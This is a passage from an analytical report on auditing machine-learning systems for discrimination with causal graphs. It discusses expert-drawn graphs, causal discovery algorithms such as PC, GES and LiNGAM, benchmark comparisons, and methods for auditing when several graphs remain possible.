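In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) report that two experts independently proposed the direct causes of a credit decision and labelled each arrow admissible or not. The experts' agreement was 0.81 for the arrows and 0.74 for the labels, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kareem and Çeliktaş settled the disputes by consulting supervisory guidance and Plečko and Bareinboim's work on causal fairness. Supervisory guidance may well settle what a lender is allowed to use, but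 it is weak evidence about which factors cause which outcomes.

High agreement also doesn't guarantee that the experts are right, since two people with similar training can make the same mistake. And the experts proposed only the arrows that lead into the decision, so their agreement doesn't cover the disputed arrow in the invented case, which is between the protected attribute and a mediator.

### What a missing arrow costs

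Kareem and Çeliktaş also tested what happens when the graph is wrong. They generated 10,000 synthetic credit applicants whose overall characteristics match totals published by the Palestine Monetary Authority. Their measure, the Causal Harm Rate, is the share of applicants whose decision would change if their gender were changed only along the forbidden routes. In one version of the data, being a woman directly lowers the log-odds of approval by 0.6. A classifier trained on that version approved 45.0% of men and 16.3% of women.

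| Graph used for the audit | Causal Harm Rate |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.430 |
| Direct arrow from gender to decision omitted | 0.012 |
| False arrow added | 0.445 |

Kareem and Çeliktaş treat anything above 0.05 as non-compliant, so deleting one arrow would turn a clear failure into a pass. By definition, the measure includes only harm along forbidden routes in the graph, and the deletion removed the route that carried the harm.

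The test added a false arrow to a system that already discriminated heavily, so it doesn't show whether a false arrow could make a fair system look unfair. An unnecessary arrow often does little damage because, if the rest of the graph is right, its estimated effect will be close to zero. A reversed arrow can do more damage, as the invented case shows.

One result from the synthetic data is also puzzling. In a version meant to represent discrimination by proxy, applicants over 55 receive a penalty, and the reported harm rate is 0.386. But gender has no effect on age in the published equations, so changing an applicant's gender couldn't change whether this penalty applies. It is safer to treat the study as a demonstration of how an omitted arrow hides harm than as a guide to the size of errors in real audits.

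### When the audited firm draws the graph

A firm that wants to pass an audit has a reason to leave out the direct arrow. Kareem and Çeliktaş propose that firms publish their graph, with its admissible and forbidden routes, before they start using a system. The signed record of each decision would then include a digital fingerprint of the graph, so any later change could be detected. A lender accused of sex discrimination could no longer redraw the graph without detection to claim that its model had used education rather than sex.

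The lender could still publish a convenient graph on the first day. The fingerprint proves that the graph has not changed, but not that it is correct. The design also assumes that whoever issues the records is honest.

Publishing the graph in advance therefore helps mostly when outsiders, such as a regulator or an organisation of disabled people, can challenge it before anyone relies on it. They should look hardest at the missing arrows. A reasonable rule would be to start with every arrow that the time order allows and require the firm to give evidence for each one it deletes, beginning with the direct arrow from the protected attribute to the decision. For an automated system, the list of inputs provides some of that evidence. The firm also shouldn't have the final say on which mediators are labelled admissible, because it could label them all admissible, leaving only the direct effect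 forbidden.

### The objection that race and sex are not separable causes

Some critics think that no expert, however honest, could draw these graphs correctly, because race and sex are not the kind of thing that belongs in them. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set out the argument, which they go on to reject, roughly as follows:

1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if her race caused her to be treated worse.
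2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular, meaning that one can intervene on race alone and trace what follows.
3. Race is socially constructed, so its effects are not modular.
4. Causal models therefore cannot represent racial discrimination.

The first premise is the usual idea behind causal fairness measures. The second is hard to give up, because the direct effect makes sense only if the employer's response to disability can be separated from disability's effect on work history.

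Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, defend it with the example of Catholicism. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility are part of what Catholicism is, though a graph might show them as effects of being Catholic. If all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, we couldn't assume that "Catholic" still meant the same thing or affected decisions in the same way. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call such relations constitutive and compare them to the relation between water and its hydrogen atoms, since water that loses a hydrogen atom is no longer water.

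They think the same is true of sex. In graduate admissions, more men than women apply to mathematics, and in their view this pattern is part of what sex means socially. A calculation that equalises the choice of department therefore changes the category whose effect it was supposed to measure. They support this with an imaginary admissions officer who dislikes attached earlobes. Rejecting people for their earlobes may be irrational or unkind, but it isn't discrimination in the sense that worries us, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If sex were only a bodily trait, rejecting women would be no different. They argue that it is different because of the social patterns that are drawn in the graph as separate "effects".

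If exclusion from work is also part of being disabled, an employer who penalises employment gaps is penalising disability itself. The division into 10 direct and 16 indirect points would then be irrelevant to whether the employer discriminates.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what it would mean to say that Nora, a rejected applicant, would have been admitted had she not been Latina. They consider three accounts of race: that it is biological, that it doesn't exist, and that it is socially constructed. In their view, only the biological account clearly allows for changing Nora's race and nothing else, and they reject it as scientifically outdated. Even with an agreed account, someone has to choose which imagined world to compare with ours, including, for example, whether Nora would have gone to the same school. Kasirzadeh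 and Smart leave room for using counterfactuals, but they list questions for designers to answer first, including what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it and why they kept the rest of the person fixed.

The objection seems to deserve the most weight when an audit makes claims about whole lives or whole societies. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that we can tell a decision-maker that a candidate is Catholic but never goes to Mass, and see how the decision-maker responds. They deny that this isolates the effect of Catholicism as a social category, but an audit of one employer may not need to. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, notes that when a firm turned someone down last week, we presumably aren't asking whether she would have got the job if she had lived her whole life as a person of another race.

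### Which measures the replies rescue

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying perceptions of race or sex instead of the traits themselves. The treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the trait, and everything earlier is background. Under this definition, the direct effect remains meaningful, as do comparisons that hold the mediators fixed. In the invented case, this supports the 10 points.

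Treating perceived race as the cause doesn't capture the total or indirect effect because, as Weinberger points out, an employer's perception of a candidate today can't explain how she came by her qualifications. Counterfactual fairness has the same difficulty. According to Kasirzadeh and Smart, Kusner and co-authors defend it partly by mentioning experiments on perceived race. But in Kusner and co-authors' law school example, a change of race also changes the student's earlier grades. Kasirzadeh and Smart add that we need some account of race to say what is being perceived.

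VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, leave race alone and imagine changing a mediator. They ask how much racial inequality would remain if socioeconomic conditions early in life had the same distribution in every group. With work history as W, the corresponding quantity in the invented case is

Remaining gap = P(Y | a₁) − Σ_w P(Y | a₀, w) P(w | a₁) = 52% − 42% = 10 points

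Giving disabled applicants the other group's mix of work histories would therefore close 16 of the 26 points. This result is the same under both graphs, as long as the change leaves everyone's disability status as it is. Under the unemployment-first graph, a real programme that prevented employment gaps would not meet this condition, because it would also prevent some disability. The auditor must still rule out hidden common causes of work history and the decision. The 16 points are similar to an indirect effect, but they don't show whether disability caused the employment gaps.

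The interpretation depends on whether the analysis controls for socioeconomic status early or later in life, as VanderWeele and Robinson explain in their *Rejoinder* (2014). Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, however, argue that knowing what would happen in a world with equalised neighbourhoods doesn't necessarily tell us whether a practice is discriminatory in the actual world.

A third reply follows *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) in treating race as a bundle of components. Researchers can't change the whole bundle, but they can change one component at a time, such as a name or a neighbourhood. Auditors can therefore still test for proxy discrimination and path-specific effects that start from a particular component, but they can't estimate a total effect of race.

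Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that race need not be separated from the traits that usually accompany it. He compares how a decision-maker responds to different files, so nobody's race has to change, and the files may differ in those traits too. If the files in the invented case contain nothing else that matters, the effect is 10 points when both groups have the same mix of work histories and 26 when each group keeps its own mix. Neither figure depends on the disputed arrow, because both describe how the system responds to files.

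The choice can change the finding. In Leavitt's reanalysis of an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, Hispanic voters showed a preference for a Hispanic candidate when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity, but no detectable preference when those traits were held equal. Like labelling mediators, this is a choice about what the audit should count.

Mossé and colleagues accept that nobody can change race without changing the things that constitute it, but deny that this is a problem. A bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one both because it is crimson and because it is red, and the two explanations are compatible. They likewise treat race as a higher-level description of features such as those connected with names, education and employment history. An auditor who takes this approach has to list the features that make up the attribute. A total effect then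 makes sense if nearly all ways of changing those features affect the decision by about the same amount. If changing the name moves the invitation rate by 2 points and changing the employment history moves it by 15, "the effect of race" has no single value.

### Giving the experts' knowledge to an algorithm

Experts who can't complete a graph may still know enough to improve one that an algorithm learns from data. Cohausz and colleagues tested this with their three tiers. They generated datasets of 500, 1,000 and 10,000 records from each of eight graphs with known arrows, then ran three algorithms to recover the arrows with and without the tiers. They repeated each setting 30 times. The algorithms were PC, which removes links between variables found to be independent; hill climbing, which changes one arrow at a time to improve a score; and LiNGAM, which uses the pattern of the random variation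 to infer direction. The table gives correct and wrong arrows as percentages of the number of arrows in the true graph.

| Algorithm | Correct, without tiers | Correct, with tiers | Wrong, without tiers | Wrong, with tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 54% | 55% | 33% | 22% |
| Hill climbing | 58% | 73% | 38% | 19% |
| LiNGAM | 52% | 69% | 98% | 68% |

With the tiers, hill climbing, the best of the three, produced half as many wrong arrows but still missed about a quarter of the true ones. The benefit was less consistent in small datasets. With 500 records, the tiers reduced wrong arrows from 54% to 33% but also correct ones from 54% to 49%. The same researchers' longer study, *Causal graphs and fairness in machine learning* (2025), also finds that background knowledge makes the learned graphs more accurate and improves fairness assessments.

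The test assumed that the background knowledge was right. Cohausz and colleagues chose their protected attributes from among the variables that had no causes in the true graph, so the top tier couldn't be wrong. An auditor who put disability in that tier might be giving the algorithm a false assumption that no amount of data would correct.

Language models are another possible source of background knowledge, and two recent projects use them to judge proposed links. In *Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026), several discovery algorithms vote on whether two variables are directly connected. A language model reads descriptions of the variables and gives each algorithm a weight from 0 to 10 for that pair, with up to 3 points based on how plausible the connection is. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, has a language model check whether a graph makes sense for a given set of real-world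 variables. The model is told to flag an arrow only if it is clearly implausible, but to count a missing arrow as a violation if a direct link would be plausible.

Auditors could be equally strict. For every missing arrow, a model could suggest how a direct effect might arise, and the experts could accept or reject the suggestion. Good results on standard test graphs would be weak evidence that the model is reliable here, because some of those graphs come with public software and may have been in its training data.

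Plausibility also can't settle the hardest cases. The standard in *CausalDS* is what is plausible "in mainstream usage", and by that standard disability and unemployment can each cause the other. Even a model trained on all the research on the subject couldn't determine which came first for this employer's applicants.

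## Learning the graph from data

Causal discovery algorithms infer causes from statistical patterns in data, since causes can't be observed directly. Binkytė and colleagues sort most of these algorithms into three families. Some test which variables are independent of one another, some search for the graph that fits the data best, and some use the shape of the random variation. All of them depend on assumptions that an auditor can check only in part.

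### Testing for independence

The best-known algorithm, PC, is named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. A second hypothetical employer can illustrate how it works. Its applicants are like those in the invented case, but its screening system ignores disability. The system invites 60% of applicants with an unbroken work history and 20% of those with gaps, so it invites 52% of the non-disabled applicants and 36% of the disabled ones.

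1. PC starts by linking every pair of variables.
2. It tests whether each pair is independent, first among all applicants and then among applicants who share the same values of other variables. It deletes the link as soon as a test finds no relation. Disability and the invitation are related overall, but applicants with the same work history have the same chance of an invitation whatever their disability status. PC therefore deletes that link.
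3. It looks for colliders. Suppose two variables have no link to each other but both link to a third. If PC had to hold the third fixed to make them independent, the third is not a collider. If it didn't, the third is a collider and both arrows point to it. Here PC had to hold work history fixed, so work history is not a collider.
4. It directs any remaining link for which one of the two directions would create a loop or a new collider.

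PC correctly links disability with work history and work history with the invitation, but it leaves both links without arrowheads because it has not determined their direction.

### Why more data doesn't settle the direction

Three graphs fit those two lines. With A for disability status, C for work history and Y for the invitation, they correspond to three ways of writing the same probability:

P(a) P(c | a) P(y | c) = P(c) P(a | c) P(y | c) = P(y) P(c | y) P(a | c)

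The table applies this to applicants who are disabled, have an unbroken history and receive an invitation.

| Graph | Share of all applicants | Total effect of disability |
|---|---|---|
| Disability → work history → invitation | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 12% | 16 points |
| Disability ← work history → invitation | 0.6 × 0.33 × 0.6 = 12% | 0 |
| Disability ← work history ← invitation | 0.44 × 0.82 × 0.33 = 12% | 0 |

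The same holds for every other combination, so data from a million more applicants would still fit all three graphs equally well. Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues make this point about a chain and its reverse in *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination* (2015). Graphs that imply the same independences form an equivalence class, and a method that uses only independences can't distinguish between them. Dates rule out the last graph in the table, which leaves a total effect of either 16 points or zero.

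PC reveals even less about the first employer's graph. Disability also affects the invitation directly there, so every pair of variables stays dependent whatever PC conditions on, and PC removes no edges. Six graphs fit the data. Requiring the invitation to come last leaves two, the disability-first and unemployment-first graphs.

An extra variable can sometimes show whether disability causes gaps in work history or gaps cause disability. Suppose the auditor also knows whether a large employer in each applicant's town shut down, which would leave some people with gaps. If disability also causes gaps, work history is a collider. Closures and disability would then be unrelated among all applicants but related among those with gaps, because someone whose gap didn't come from a closure is more likely to be disabled. If gaps cause disability instead, closures and disability would be related among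 all applicants but unrelated among those with the same work history. PC can distinguish these patterns. This method fails if closures also damage health other than through gaps, or if disability causes some people's gaps and gaps cause other people's disability.

### What the tests take for granted

PC assumes that the true graph has no loops and that no hidden factor affects two of the recorded variables. It also assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only because the graph separates them, not because two effects cancel.

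Cancellation can plausibly occur in discrimination cases, since an employer may try to compensate for a disadvantage. Suppose the second employer raises disabled applicants' chances by 16 points, to 76% with an unbroken history and 36% with gaps. It now invites 52% of each group. PC finds disability and the invitation unrelated among all applicants and deletes the link, although the system uses disability directly. Because PC deleted the link without holding work history fixed, it also makes work history a collider, so the invitation appears to cause the work history. An auditor would notice that this arrow runs backwards in time, but might not notice that the arrow from disability to the invitation is missing.

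Sample size also matters, because PC deletes a link whenever a test fails to detect a relation, and tests on small samples often miss real ones. At the first employer, the direct effect of disability is 10 points. By a rough calculation, a test with a 1% significance threshold would detect this effect more than nine times in ten with 2,000 applicants, but less than one time in ten with 100. So when a firm supplies little data, the learned graph is more likely to show no direct discrimination.

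FCI (Fast Causal Inference) extends PC to allow for hidden causes, so its output has more kinds of marks. A two-headed arrow means that a hidden factor affects both variables. An arrow with a small circle at its tail means that the second variable doesn't cause the first, but the first may cause the second, or a hidden factor may affect both. FCI still needs faithfulness and reliable tests. It produces fewer false conclusions than PC when there are hidden causes, but it often leaves more of the graph undecided.

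### Scoring graphs and reading the noise

GES (Greedy Equivalence Search) gives each candidate graph a score, usually the Bayesian information criterion:

score = log-likelihood − (log n / 2) × number of parameters

The log-likelihood measures how well the graph fits the data, n is the number of records, and the last term penalises complicated graphs. GES repeatedly adds the link that raises the score most until no addition raises it, then removes links until no removal raises it. It assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the statistical model behind the score is right. GES can't distinguish between the three graphs in the table above, which are in the same equivalence class, because they all have five parameters and the same likelihood, and therefore the same score.

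Bonchi and co-authors combine a score with a time order supplied by the analyst. Their method, the Suppes-Bayes causal network (SBCN), treats each value of a variable, such as "has gaps", as a separate event. It allows an arrow from event h to event e only if h doesn't come later than e and P(e | h) > P(e | not h), and then uses the Bayesian information criterion to remove unnecessary arrows. The probability condition is symmetrical, because if gaps are more common among people with a disability, then disability is also more common among people with gaps. Any confidence about an arrow's direction therefore has to come from the analyst's time order.

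LiNGAM (Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model) can narrow an equivalence class down to a single graph. It assumes that all effects are linear, that there are no hidden common causes, and that the random variation is not Gaussian. Suppose a health score X is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a work score Y equals X plus noise that is also spread evenly between −1 and 1. Y is then scattered equally widely around its predicted value whatever the value of X, but the spread of X depends on Y. When Y is 0, X could be anything from −1 to 1, but when Y is 2, X must be 1. This asymmetry shows that X affects Y and not the other way round. If X and the noise were both Gaussian, the scatter would be even in both directions, and the data would not show which variable affects the other.

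LiNGAM is therefore of limited use for auditing, because disability, sex and an invitation are yes-or-no variables that don't fit its equations.

### What discovery does to a fairness result

Later studies of causal discovery and fairness build on an experiment by Binkytė and colleagues, who began with data simulated from a known graph. The graph had six variables and seven arrows, with linear effects and Gaussian noise. With 100,000 samples, PC, FCI and GES all directed the same four arrows correctly and left the other three links undirected. A larger sample would not have helped, because reversing some of those three arrows and adjusting the effect strengths gives the same distribution of data. But if an auditor knew that one particular variable came before another, they could direct two of the three links.

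LiNGAM directed every link when run on the same data but got the structure wrong, because Gaussian noise violates its assumptions. It recovered the true graph when Binkytė and co-authors switched to uniform noise. A fully directed graph isn't evidence of a better method, because LiNGAM returns one whether or not its assumptions hold.

Binkytė and co-authors then turned to the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, which include race, sex, age, prior offences and whether the person committed a violent offence within two years. The outcome is reoffending, not anyone's decision, so "discrimination" is a loose word for these effects. They treated prior offences as an admissible mediator, and age and sex as proxies if race affected them. When an algorithm left a link undirected, they tried both directions and reported the range.

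The total effect of race was 12.5 percentage points, the same as the plain gap, in graphs where race had no confounders. It was 5.0 points in a graph allowed by FCI where age and sex were both confounders. Indirect discrimination, meaning the effect through proxies, varied even more. In PC's graphs, it was 9.6 points against non-white defendants if race affected both age and sex. Reversing the arrow between race and age changed it to 6.4 points in their favour. In GES's graphs, the same reversal reduced it from 8.4 points to zero.

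Many of the graphs behind these ranges are hard to believe. PC linked race to both age and sex, and its tests ruled out graphs in which both arrows point to race. Every graph in its equivalence class therefore has race affecting age or sex, when in reality it affects neither. The links more plausibly come from an unusual mix of people in the dataset, which PC can't represent. The swing from 9.6 to −6.4 shows that one arrow can reverse a result, but not that a careful auditor would have considered both values credible.

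PC and FCI included a direct arrow from race to reoffending, while GES and SBCN didn't. Equivalence classes can't explain this disagreement, because all the graphs in a class have the same links. With enough data and correct assumptions, PC and GES should have agreed. Binkytė and co-authors point to the threshold for accepting a link, which suggests that the evidence for this arrow was close to that threshold. An auditor who had run only GES would have reported a direct effect of zero.

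### Tests against an expert's graph

Learned graphs are hard to evaluate outside simulations because nobody knows the true graph. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) uses an expert's graph in place of the true one. The dataset covers 299 heart-failure patients and 13 variables, with gender as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. The comparison considers only which variables are linked and ignores the direction of the arrows. The expert's graph has 27 links.

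| Algorithm | Links reported | Also in the expert's graph | Share of the expert's links found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 11 | 7 | 26% |
| FCI | 11 | 7 | 26% |
| GES | 7 | 6 | 22% |
| LiNGAM | 13 | 10 | 37% |

Even the best algorithm missed 17 of the expert's 27 links. The results are still better than chance, since 13 links picked at random from the 78 possible pairs would include only four or five of the expert's. LiNGAM came first although the data include yes-or-no variables such as diabetes and death, which its model doesn't allow for.

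The direct effect of gender on death was −6.88% under the expert's graph and +3.17% under FCI's. The indirect effect also changed sign, from −4.48% to +5.03%. Neither reversal means much by itself, because the standard deviations of both effects exceeded 39% under the expert's graph, and Nagesh and co-authors say that the direct effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero under both graphs.

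The change in each variable's role is better evidence because it follows from the graphs, not from noisy estimates. The expert's graph has several mediators between gender and death. FCI's graph has only one, ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps with each beat), and everything else contributes to the spurious effect. An auditor using FCI's graph would have treated most of the patients' medical differences as unrelated to any effect of gender.

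The expert's graph is not a very reliable benchmark either. It comes from one specialist and the medical literature, and it contains loops, which all four algorithms rule out. At least one arrow, from follow-up to death, is questionable. Nagesh and co-authors justify it by arguing that poor follow-up raises the risk of dying, but the variable measures how long each patient was monitored. Death ends the monitoring, so some of the influence must run the other way. Some of the links the algorithms "missed" may therefore be errors in the expert's graph.

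The same research group avoided this problem in Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, by using data simulated from a known graph of Alzheimer's disease. In that graph, sex affects a cognitive test score only through brain volume, with an effect of −0.572. The group gave the algorithms 100 records and checked whether the graph each one produced included this route.

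PC missed the true route from sex to the test score, as did NOTEARS and DAGMA, which search for a graph by continuous optimisation. All three therefore gave an effect of exactly zero. GES correctly found a negative effect, but its graph contained nine routes between the two, and the effect along the true one had the wrong sign. The effects along the nine routes largely cancelled, leaving a total of −0.843.

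Language models, which were given only the names and descriptions of the variables, did no better on this point. The method that drew the most accurate graphs overall missed the route in all five of its runs. In its last step, the model removes weakly justified arrows, and in three runs this deleted every remaining arrow from sex. A graph can therefore get most of its arrows right and still be wrong about the route that the audit is about. Auditors should be especially suspicious of an estimate of exactly zero, because the algorithm may have dropped an arrow and the estimate has no margin of error to reflect that possibility.

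### The same census data, opposite answers

The Adult dataset, an extract from US census records, is a standard test case in which the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Binkytė et al. and Zanna et al. both ran PC, FCI and GES on it, and the resulting graphs differed in whether they included a direct arrow from sex to income.

| | Binkytė's set-up | Zanna's set-up |
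|---|---|---|
| PC | No direct arrow | Direct arrow |
| GES | No direct arrow | Direct arrow |
| FCI | No direct arrow | Unresolved |
| Variables | Sex, age, education, marital status, type of employer, working hours, income | Also race, occupation and household relationship |
| Time order | Three tiers | None reported |
| Test threshold | 1% | None reported |

The choice of variables should have the opposite effect, even though it seems the obvious explanation. With perfect tests and no hidden causes, adding variables could remove a direct arrow but never create one. This is because PC deletes the link between sex and income if holding some set of other variables fixed makes the two independent, and any such set among seven variables is still available when the auditor adds three more.

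Tests can make errors in practice, and one of the added variables, household relationship, could cause some. Its values, such as "husband" and "wife", reveal both sex and marital status. When two columns overlap this much, PC may delete a link it should have kept and then stop using that variable in later tests. As a result, a direct arrow from sex to income could remain in the graph.

The time order probably explains part of FCI's result, since placing income after sex removes one source of doubt about the link between them. It has less effect on whether PC finds a link at all. It may matter more for GES, which builds its graph one step at a time, so forbidding an early step can lead to a different graph.

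The type of test may be the better explanation, though this is a guess. If the software treats the category codes for marital status as numbers on a scale, holding marital status fixed removes only part of its influence on income. Because sex is related to marital status, it would then appear to explain some of the remainder. Both PC and GES would therefore include a direct arrow from sex to income, since with more than 32,000 records even a small remainder would pass a strict threshold.

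The way to find out is to start from Binkytė's set-up and change one thing at a time, first adding the three variables, then dropping the tiers, then changing the test. As things stand, neither result is good evidence about whether sex directly affects income. Zanna and co-authors, who draw a similar conclusion from their own three graphs, recommend reporting that an algorithm found no route "under this specification" rather than that the attribute has no effect.

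The size of the effects also depends on the graph. Binkytė and co-authors' estimates of the total effect of sex on income ran from 15.7 to 19.6 points. For PC and FCI, indirect discrimination ran from −0.3 to 18.4 points, depending mainly on whether age was a confounder or a mediator. Sex doesn't change anyone's age, so an auditor could reasonably reject the graphs in which age is a mediator. That would leave an estimate of −0.3 points for PC and FCI, but the algorithms would still differ. GES's estimate with age as a confounder is 11.9 points, because its graph has no route from sex to income through education alone.

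### How the algorithms do on real data with known answers

Most evidence that causal discovery works comes from simulations. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), several of the standard test networks, including models of lung disease and car insurance, are purely synthetic. The paper lists only a few alternatives with real or controlled data, such as measurements of signalling proteins in cells.

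*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems and 13 real datasets with published graphs. Its main score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that are found. The comparison also included a control that puts the variables in random order and then runs regressions. In the table, GIES is a version of GES that can also use experimental data. CDFM and FoundCause are neural networks trained to recognise causal patterns using large collections of example systems.

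| Method | F1 on synthetic systems | F1 on real datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Random-order control | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.21 |

On real data, PC and LiNGAM did slightly worse than the random-order control. This gives an auditor no reason to trust them, although 13 datasets with widely varying scores are too few to prove that they are worse than chance. The score may also underrate PC, which leaves some links undirected on purpose. Li and co-authors point out that nobody has independently verified the published graphs used for scoring, so errors in those graphs may explain part of the shortfall.

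*FoundCause* (2026) presents a model that allows for hidden causes and was trained only on simulated systems. The model came first by a wide margin on simulated data but scored only as well as the control on real data. Its success seems to depend on how closely the test data resemble the systems it was trained on, and an employer's records may not resemble them at all.

More records would not fix this. In Li and co-authors' simulations with 30 variables, most of the improvement came between 100 and 1,000 records, and the scores levelled off after about 2,000. Experiments may help more. The best method reached 0.46 on the seven real datasets with experimental records when those records were included.

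Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, built two computer-controlled devices, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, and confirmed the causal arrows by experiment, so errors in the reference graph are less of a concern. GES found the strong linear effects of the light source on the sensors. It did poorly on the polarising filters, whose effect is nonlinear, and on some small lamps, whose effect is weak. PCMCI+, an algorithm for time-series data, did about as well as random guessing on the wind tunnel, even though it was designed for that kind of data.

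Weak effects are the most worrying for an auditor. Direct discrimination of a few percentage points is weak compared with the influence of qualifications or income, so an algorithm is likely to leave its arrow out of the graph. People's lives also contain far more hidden causes than a light tunnel does.

The 13 real datasets in *CausalArena* cover subjects such as shellfish, concrete, the weather and web traffic, and none comes from hiring, lending or the courts. The benchmark's closest material to an audit is a set of 100 invented scenarios, some about credit, education and government services. PC scored 0.33 on these scenarios and FoundCause scored 0.63, but FoundCause did about as well on the other simulated systems and still failed on real data.

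An auditor therefore has no good grounds for calling a graph "reliably learned" if an algorithm produced it from ordinary records alone. A learned graph is more useful as a source of questions. If PC finds a link that the experts left out, they should explain why they left it out. A missing link deserves less weight, and the auditor can estimate how much less by simulating a few hundred datasets, each as large as the real one, from a graph that includes the direct arrow, and running the algorithm on each. If the algorithm finds the arrow in only half of them, its failure to find the arrow in the employer's records is weak evidence about whether the employer discriminates.

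## Auditing when several graphs remain possible

Even after combining expert knowledge with an algorithm's output, an auditor often still has several possible graphs. In the invented screening case there are two, and the total effect of disability is 26 percentage points under one and 10 under the other. Researchers have tried keeping only the conclusions that all the graphs support, learning a coarser graph that is easier to get right, and repeating the whole audit under every graph. They developed most of these methods to train fair prediction models, so an auditor has to adapt them.

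### What all the remaining graphs agree on

A partially directed graph shows a whole equivalence class in one drawing. A link has an arrowhead if it points the same way in every graph of the class, and none if it doesn't. Expert knowledge, such as a time order, can add more arrowheads. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, sort the variables in such a graph by their relation to the protected attribute:

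- The attribute affects a definite descendant in every remaining graph, either directly or through other variables.
- It affects a definite non-descendant in none of them.
- It affects a possible descendant in some graphs but not in others.

In the invented case, work history is a possible descendant of disability.

A variable can be a definite descendant of the attribute even if the graph shows no directed path between them. Suppose disability has undirected links to work history and credit record, which are not linked to each other but each have an arrow to a screening score. If both undirected links pointed towards disability, it would be a collider, and the auditor would have detected that from the data. At least one link must therefore point away from disability, so disability affects the score in every possible graph, through work history, credit record or both. The auditor can report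 this effect without knowing its route. Zuo and colleagues prove a general version of this rule, which lets a program classify every variable without listing all the graphs.

In "Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph", the strictest model, Fair, uses only variables that are definitely not descendants of the protected attribute. FairRelax also uses possible descendants, which makes it more accurate but may make it unfair. An auditor can likewise sort the inputs of an existing system into definite non-descendants, possible descendants and definite descendants.

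| Inputs the system uses | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| Definite non-descendants only | Counterfactually fair under every remaining graph |
| Some possible descendants, no definite ones | The attribute affects an input under some graphs, and perhaps under all of them, so the system may be unfair |
| At least one definite descendant | The attribute affects an input under every graph, so the auditor must measure whether the output changes |

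The auditor has to consider possible descendants together. In the example above, work history and credit record are each only a possible descendant of disability, but disability affects at least one of them in every graph. The last row is not an automatic failure because, as Zuo and colleagues acknowledge, a system could combine several affected inputs so that the effects cancel.

The first row is reliable only if the graph is. In Zuo and colleagues' simulations with ten variables, changing the protected attribute moved predictions by an average of 0.200 for a model that simply left the attribute out, 0.023 for FairRelax and zero for Fair. These results used an equivalence class derived from the true graph. When they used GES to learn the class from the simulated data instead, the average change for Fair rose to 0.079, almost the same as FairRelax's 0.084.

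If nothing in the graph affects the protected attribute, every other variable is either definitely a descendant of it or definitely not. Every link at the attribute then points away from it, and each arrow along a route forces the next one, because reversing it would create a collider inconsistent with the data. Zuo and colleagues made this assumption about sex in data on 395 school students. The learned graph had four definite descendants of sex: study time, going out with friends, and alcohol consumption on weekdays and at weekends. A model that excluded these four variables predicted grades almost as well as one that excluded only sex, with an error of 3.51 against 3.48.

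The assumption is safe for sex at birth but not for disability.

### Which undirected links matter

An auditor who knows that an effect exists may still not know how large it is. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, study when interventional fairness has the same value in every remaining graph. They draw an arrow from every recorded feature to the system's output. These arrows are certain because the output is a known function of the features, so an auditor only needs a graph of the features.

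The measure fixes the protected attribute and any admissible variables. It has a single value exactly when no undirected link joins a fixed variable to one that is not fixed. In the invented case, if the auditor fixes only disability, its undirected link to work history is of this kind, and the total effect could be 26 or 10 points. If work history is admissible and the auditor fixes both, the direction of the link does not matter, and the difference is 10 points under either graph. An auditor can run this check before spending money to find out the direction of a link.

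When a link does cross the boundary, Zuo and colleagues try each direction and average the resulting unfairness. The average can serve as a penalty during training but is misleading in an audit. The average of 26 and 10 is 18, which is not the total effect under either graph. At the second employer, whose system uses work history and ignores disability, the effect is either 16 points or zero, so an average of 8 would be wrong whichever graph is true. It is better to report both values and name the arrow whose direction determines which one is correct.

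Weighting the graphs doesn't solve this. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) describes a method by Singh and co-authors that weights each candidate graph by how well it fits the data. But graphs in the same equivalence class fit equally well, so the two graphs in the invented case would get equal weights and the answer would again be 18. Unequal weights would have to come from outside the data, such as from experts.

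The 2024 result also has a limited scope. It assumes no hidden common causes, and it doesn't extend to path-specific effects or counterfactual fairness.

### Learning arrows between groups of variables

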